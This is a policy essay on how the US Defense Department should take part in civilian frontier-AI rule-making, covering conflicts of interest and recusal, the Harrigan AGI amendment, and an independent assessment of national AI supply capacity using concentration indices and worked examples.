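The military has more power over radio spectrum. The Commerce Department manages the frequencies that federal agencies use, but under a 1999 law the Defense Department need not give up a band it mainly uses until the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Commerce and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly certify that a replacement would restore essential military capability. This near-veto has a practical basis, because two users of the same frequency can interfere with each other. The argument for a military veto over AI is much weaker, because a civilian who runs a model doesn't stop the Army from running it.

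The Treasury chairs the committee that reviews foreign investment, and Defense is a full member. The committee can clear a foreign company's purchase of an American one, but only the president can block it. The Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat but has no vote. This separation between supplying secret evidence and making the decision would also suit frontier AI rules. However, the review process, like export licensing, is largely confidential and deals with one case at a time.

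### The department's own preparations

Congress also created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee within the Defense Department through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it. The committee is to consider future systems more capable than today's, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), and recommend how the department should evaluate, adopt and control them. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, about the same time as the Super Intelligence Force's. The committee could share its findings with civilian rule-makers, but Congress set it up mainly to shape military policy.

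*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a proposal from June 2026, would go further by having the CDAO lead an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the 2027 defence bill. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of fields, including weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and self-improvement. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, submitted the amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor.

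The CDAO would review developers' safety frameworks and run exercises on how advanced AI might cause a crisis. It would then write response plans that cover how to coordinate with AI developers and the owners of computing clusters. Its analysts would track China's progress, and it would teach generals, admirals and senior civilian executives about AI, including the difficulties of controlling it.

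The amendment would also give the CDAO a role in civil rules. The CDAO would work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the foreign investment committee and the Department of Energy, recommend changes to export control lists and investment screening, and advise Congress on legislation. None of the forums of 2023 to 2026 gave a defence office that buys AI such a broad mandate.

The text hardly addresses supply. The CDAO's definitions of AGI would inform procurement requirements, and its analysts would record China's supply chain dependencies, but the text does not expressly require a similar record of the department's own dependence on commercial models. Adding a duty to report which military systems would lose support if a given model became unavailable would fill much of the gap that Dahlgren identified.

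Two other provisions could create conflicts of interest. Staff would spend at least 90 days at leading AI companies to keep their skills current, and the amendment sets no waiting period before they can work on contracts or rules affecting those companies. The CDAO would also study whether the department should run its own secure project to build AGI. If the department ran such a project, it would be advising Congress on rules for companies that were both its suppliers and its competitors.

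### Limiting undue influence

Because the department is a customer, its evidence is useful but not impartial. Publishing its position would help others judge that evidence. A written submission on a draft rule could state which offices contributed, where they disagreed and what figures they used, with secret details removed. The department should publish it before public comments close, so that companies and civil society groups can respond.

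Recusal is harder to arrange. Federal law bars officials from decisions that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are discussing a job. It generally doesn't cover an official who is bargaining with a company on the government's behalf, as Emil Michael was with Anthropic. Warner's bill has a recusal rule for board members, but it is unclear whether a better bargaining position for the Pentagon would count as a benefit to a member's employer.

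A stricter rule could bar officials who are negotiating with a developer from drafting or voting on measures that affect that developer, but still let them answer written questions. Few people in government understand these contracts, so barring these officials from giving evidence as well would lose much of the knowledge that wider participation is meant to bring in.

Equal access for civil society groups would also need a specific rule. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires committees with outside members to be balanced and to meet in public, but it exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials. An interagency group could therefore consult the Pentagon for months without inviting the American Civil Liberties Union.

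Most civil society groups could not attend classified discussions. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a reserve of AI experts from companies and universities who already hold clearances. Congress could open a similar reserve to specialists in civil liberties and consumer protection. For unclassified discussions, Congress could require officials who brief contractors on a draft rule to offer civil society groups the same briefing at the same time.

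## An independent assessment of national AI capacity

An estimate of what the armed forces would lose under a rule has to start from what the country's AI industry can supply and how easily it could make up for a loss. Nobody seems to have published this information for the United States in a form that a defence buyer could use. In the CSIS brief, Dahlgren urged the CDAO and other defence offices to gather it through an independent assessment of the country's capacity. He also wanted the officials carrying out the department's industrial strategy to study the market for foundation models.

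### Independent of whom

The CDAO could avoid relying on industry's claims by collecting its own figures, but it would still belong to a department that buys from the companies it was assessing. It also reports to Emil Michael, who negotiates with those companies. A university or nonprofit group has no such contracts to protect, but it can't examine classified programmes or make a company answer its questions, and its donors may have interests of their own.

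The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is part of the government, but it works for Congress, so the departments it examines don't control it. In May 2026 it published a framework for assessing American competitiveness in AI, a task it described as challenging. GAO thinks a competitive country also has to consider the risks of deploying AI, such as job losses and higher energy use. A procurement office would be less likely to include those risks in its assessment.

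An assessor inside the department may also be short-lived. Dahlgren wanted Task Force Lima, the CDAO's generative AI group, to compare open and closed models for military uses. The department closed the group in late 2024, and its successor prioritized pilot projects.

### What an assessor would measure

The United States has most of the world's installed AI computing power, but in 2022 it made none of the most advanced chips. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defense*, Gaskins's study for the Pentagon's industrial base policy office, cites a forecast that the American share of advanced chip production will reach 28 percent by 2032. Until then, a conflict in East Asia could leave the country with full data centres and no way to expand them. An assessor should therefore count installed chips separately from the supply of new ones.

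Power is easier to measure, as long as the assessor counts grid connections and ignores announcements. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. Power infrastructure takes years to build. They also cite a survey in which Americans' opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months, so a forecast that assumes every planned site will open is probably too high.

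Data is harder to measure, because a large dataset may be of poor quality or legally restricted. The government owns much of the data useful for military systems. Respondents to a 2024 Pentagon request for comments complained that defence data sat in isolated repositories, which kept suppliers from using it to develop models. A practical measure would be how long a cleared contractor waits for the data it needs to retune a particular system.

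A count of skilled people depends on who qualifies. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers only jobs that require specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI. Including everyone who uses AI at work would give a much larger number but little information about who could retrain a model. Immigration also affects the supply of skilled people. More than half of the computer scientists with graduate degrees working in the United States were born abroad, according to research that Gaskins cites. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford University's AI Index, report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

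Private American investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier developers borrow far ahead of their earnings and depend on investors' continued confidence. An assessor could ask which developers would survive a year without raising new money.

The remaining components are the developers and the firms that can adapt and maintain a model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of fine-tuning an open-weight model for national needs at less than $10 million, while a single frontier training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. An assessor would need separate lists of firms that can train a leading model and firms that could fine-tune or repair one made by someone else.

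### Building models and putting them to military use

A country can lead in building models and still be slow to use them. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American closed ones by three to six months, and one from the research group Epoch AI that puts the gap at about seven months. The article calls the American lead "effectively meaningless" militarily because armed forces need years to absorb new technology.

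That claim goes too far for cyber operations, where an agency can use a new model against an enemy's software without redesigning a weapon. It is more convincing for aircraft and command systems. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. Closing that gap takes clean data, secure places to run the software, clear lines of authority and a way to connect the software to much older equipment, none of which a better model provides.

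An assessment should report the two kinds of capacity separately because they can call for different policies. A rule that drives out a developer does real damage if the country has too few, but if the delay comes from testing and certification, another developer would face the same delay. Useful measures of military use include the time from prototype to approval and the share of systems that still work without a network. Civilian figures are a poor substitute. Stanford's AI Index ranks the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 percent, but that figure covers the whole economy, not the military specifically.

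### A worked example on concentration

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each supplier's market share in percent and add the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. The markets in this table are illustrative and do not describe the real AI industry.

| Suppliers | Calculation | Index |
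|---|---|---|
| Eight with equal shares | 8 × 12.5² | 1,250 |
| Four with equal shares | 4 × 25² | 2,500 |
| Three with equal shares | 3 × 33.3² | about 3,333 |
| One with 70 percent, three with 10 percent each | 70² + 3 × 10² | 5,200 |

If one of four equal suppliers leaves and the others divide its customers evenly, the index rises from 2,500 to about 3,333. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so even a market with four equal suppliers meets that standard. The last row also has four suppliers, but a buyer depends mostly on one of them.

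The index can make a market look safer than it is. Suppose the eight developers in the first row all use chips from the same manufacturer. The index would be 1,250 for models but 10,000 for chips, and a fire at that manufacturer's plant would affect all eight developers. The same problem arises if eight contractors offer adapted versions of one company's base model.

Unequal quality has a similar effect. If only one of four suppliers has a model good enough to find flaws in naval software, the Navy faces a monopoly for that task, regardless of the index for the whole market.

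The index also doesn't measure how long it takes to switch models. An office can replace a chatbot in an afternoon, but engineers may need a year to retest a weapon. Hegseth's strategy memorandum of January 2026, quoted in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026), requires system designs to allow "component replacement at commercial velocity". An assessor could check this by replacing the model in a few systems as a trial and timing the work.

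An index based on revenue would also give no share to an open-weight model that people download for free, even if that model keeps a closed supplier's prices down. For a defence buyer, it would be better to calculate the index separately for chips, base models and maintenance contractors, and to list the switching time next to each result.

Officials already worry about relying on too few companies. When President Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI in June 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) blamed the old one for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* includes a call to guard against "capture by a few firms". Figures from an independent assessment would help show how serious the problem is, and in which part of the supply chain.

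### What the government has measured

The Pentagon already sends Congress an annual report on the health of its industrial base. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2019 Industrial Capabilities Report to Congress* (2020) cost about $91,000 to prepare, roughly half for staff time. Surveying AI companies, requiring them to provide data and checking their answers would cost more, but a first assessment using existing records need not be expensive.

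These reports have not always treated AI as something the industrial base supplies. According to the Global Electronics Association's *U.S. DoD Releases Report on Health of U.S. Industrial Base*, one edition warned that AI and other new technologies would not "wave away" problems such as the decline of American circuit board manufacturing. A Pentagon advisory board has since recommended, in the Department of Defense's *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2026), adopting the broader concept of a "National Security Industrial Base" that includes commercial capacity as well as traditional contractors. Frontier AI developers would clearly count under that definition.

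Gaskins's study, which came from the acquisition side of the department, is the closest to what Dahlgren wanted. It found the United States ahead in making models and founding companies but weak in chip supply and skilled staff. American organisations produced 61 notable AI models in 2023, compared with 21 in the European Union and 15 in China. From 2013 to 2023 the country produced 5,509 AI start-ups, nearly four times as many as China.

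A programme manager can't use those totals to work out how many companies could take over the maintenance of a particular system. The study mainly examined whether defence firms could build AI into their products. It is also hard to call the study independent, because it drew on 48 voluntary responses to a request for comments and the department repeated a chip forecast from the semiconductor industry's own trade association, though that forecast may be right.

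The Commerce Department has a stronger tool, because companies must answer its surveys of the defence industrial base. But its Bureau of Industry and Security seems never to have put into force the 2024 proposal to extend the surveys to frontier developers, and it has published no findings on these developers that could serve as a baseline.

President Biden ordered a broader assessment in October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) gave the director of the National Economic Council 180 days to coordinate an economic assessment of the American private sector's competitive advantage in AI and the risks to it. The memorandum suggested covering chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and the electricity it needs, and institutions with enough money and data to develop frontier models. In *Statement from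 National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, Brainard (2024) said the country should not take its lead for granted, because other critical technologies had moved offshore for lack of public support.

The assessment was due in April 2025, three months after Trump took office. It does not seem to have been published, though officials may have prepared it privately. The memorandum that ordered it is no longer in force.

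Biden's Council of Economic Advisers did finish a companion study of skilled workers. Its *AI Talent Report* (2025), published six days before he left office, discussed ways to attract and keep more foreign graduates and to draw capable workers from other fields. The same memorandum told the Director of National Intelligence to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and how foreign actors might disrupt them. No public version of that list has appeared, which isn't surprising, since it would be useful to saboteurs as well as defence planners.

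CAISI measures how capable foreign models are. In July 2026 it and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the results. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, whereas the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41. In ten attempts on a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

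The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison was with what those models can do rather than what customers normally get. Kimi K3's overall cyber score also rested on the single set of 41 tasks. The evaluation still helps a defence buyer judge how good a freely available substitute is at one kind of work, but it can't show whether the United States has enough developers, chips or maintenance contractors.

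### What outsiders have measured

Epoch AI's data are especially useful for tracking costs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite its estimate that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a company that can only just afford a frontier run today would need about 12 times as much money in two years. An assessor who assumes that every current developer will stay in the market is probably too optimistic.

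In an August 2026 paper on countries that have no frontier developer, Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier models independently. Even those two countries rely on foreign suppliers, such as Taiwanese chip factories and the makers of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and some of its 2026 cost figures come from consultants' websites, so the figures are best read as rough estimates.

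The paper divides AI capacity into parts that a country can acquire separately. Britain could not cheaply train a rival to the best American models, but it could run open or licensed models on domestic computers for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. It could also hire its own testing staff. A British assessment would therefore focus on which services would stop if Washington restricted access again, as it did in June 2026, and how quickly a domestic system could replace them.

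*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), published by the World Internet Conference in November 2026, examined 24 countries using 22 indicators. The indicators cover rules and institutions, so they don't provide a ready-made ranking of national capacity. A country could do well on many of them without owning any advanced chips. Sixteen countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only five had them for controlling how AI is deployed. The report also leaves out military uses. Its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, so it calls for the same caution as an American study that relied on American companies.

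### Comparing supply with and without a rule

This example again uses a rule requiring a licence to publish the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The assessor has to describe what the Defense Department could obtain over the next two years with and without the rule. All the quantities here are invented.

The department finds that 40 of its systems use language models and that 12 of those run on open weights. Nine of the 12 use models below the threshold, so the rule doesn't directly affect them. The other three use larger models.

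The assessor then asks who would publish large models if Congress did nothing. Five American companies do so now, but two plan to stop for commercial reasons. The rule doesn't cause those two exits, so the baseline is three companies. With the rule in place, one of the three obtains licences and the other two decide not to apply. If the three would have had equal shares, the concentration index for new large open models rises from 3,333 to 10,000.

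The three affected systems keep working if the department has kept its copies of the weights and the means to run them, as Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to do. But the department loses a choice of newer models to upgrade to. The first system summarises documents and could move to a closed model in a month. The second helps plan repairs and would need six months. The third runs inside vehicles that lose contact with the network, and testing a replacement would take 18 months.

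Foreign models might fill the gap for civilian companies, but the department has fewer options. Congress has banned it from using the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, so an assessor could not count DeepSeek's models as substitutes. This is one reason an economist's estimate for the whole country might understate the effect on the armed forces.

The result would be more useful to legislators than a general warning about national security. One system out of 40 has a serious problem, and Congress might solve it by letting the developer give new weights to cleared contractors without publishing them. If the assessor had found 20 such systems, the argument against the rule would be much stronger. Legislators would still have to weigh the finding against the testers' evidence on how dangerous it would be to publish the weights.

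### Where an assessment could go wrong

AI companies hold much of the evidence on national AI capacity. Singh, who writes about security, argues that nobody outside the AI laboratories can measure who is ahead, so the numbers come from people who profit from them. She is largely right about models still in development, but federal agencies already hold records of military contracts and can get good information on chip shipments and power connections without asking an AI developer.

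Officials could fill many of the remaining gaps by requiring developers to report their computing power, their main suppliers, and how long they could keep running if one of those suppliers failed. The burden on small firms is a fair concern. In July 2025 GAO considered a similar requirement for defence suppliers to disclose their foreign dependencies, and concluded that the Department of Defense should test the costs and challenges. A trial with a dozen AI suppliers would be a sensible first step.

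American law can't make Chinese companies answer the survey. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China has models it hasn't released, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. An assessor can therefore be much more confident about what the United States can supply than about how it compares with China.

Sponsors also have interests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) came from the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's own economists. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), it found that the United States was sustaining its lead in AI and presented the president's policies as important to that success. The figures may be accurate, but readers have good reason to check them. A Pentagon assessment would deserve the same scrutiny,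 since the department might exaggerate a shortage to get more money or play one down to defend an earlier decision.

If the assessor published its method, outside reviewers could check the assessment by repeating the calculations. The assessor should define "supplier", "substitute" and "switching time" before collecting the data, so that nobody can adjust the definitions to suit the result. Reviewers would need access to the underlying figures and permission to publish their disagreements, and they should have no contracts with the companies or offices under review.

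Results would also go out of date quickly. Gaskins's count of notable models described 2023, about two years before her study appeared. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a developer could reach the same performance two years later with an eighth of the computing power, so a two-year-old list of firms able to reach it would be far too short.

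Chip factories and power lines take years to build, so an annual update is enough for them. Models and suppliers change faster, and the assessor could review them every three months and again whenever a major supplier leaves the market. A narrow test can be quicker, as when CAISI and its British counterpart published their findings on Kimi K3 seven days after Moonshot announced the model.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. A full assessment would reveal which military systems depend on which companies, and firms would object to competitors seeing their figures. Publishing only totals helps less than in a larger industry, because if a total covers just two developers, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. The assessor might have to publish ranges and let reviewers with security clearances confirm that they fairly represent the secret data.

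The remaining worry is that a ranking would encourage an arms race. Singh points out that Hegseth's memorandum treats an AI arms race as a settled fact and concludes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A report that ranked the United States behind other countries would support that conclusion, and one that ranked it ahead might too, because officials could say the lead was fragile.

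Believing their country is ahead can also make officials more willing to negotiate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China about AI because it was ahead. A ranking's effect would therefore depend a good deal on who used it. But an assessor does not need to produce one. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say their sample should not be read as a ranking, and they list countries alphabetically within income groups. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also co-written the 2018 warning about talk of an AI race.

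A defence assessment could avoid the problem by measuring supply against need. For example, it could cover whether the Army can keep a repair system running for a year after losing its main AI supplier, which doesn't depend on how many models China released that month. Journalists and politicians might still turn the figures into a league table, but the assessment would not include one.

No single office is well placed to do all of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security has the power to question companies, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment can ask programme offices what they use. GAO answers to neither, so it could review the method and publish its criticisms. The work would have to start with a list of the commercial models that military systems depend on.
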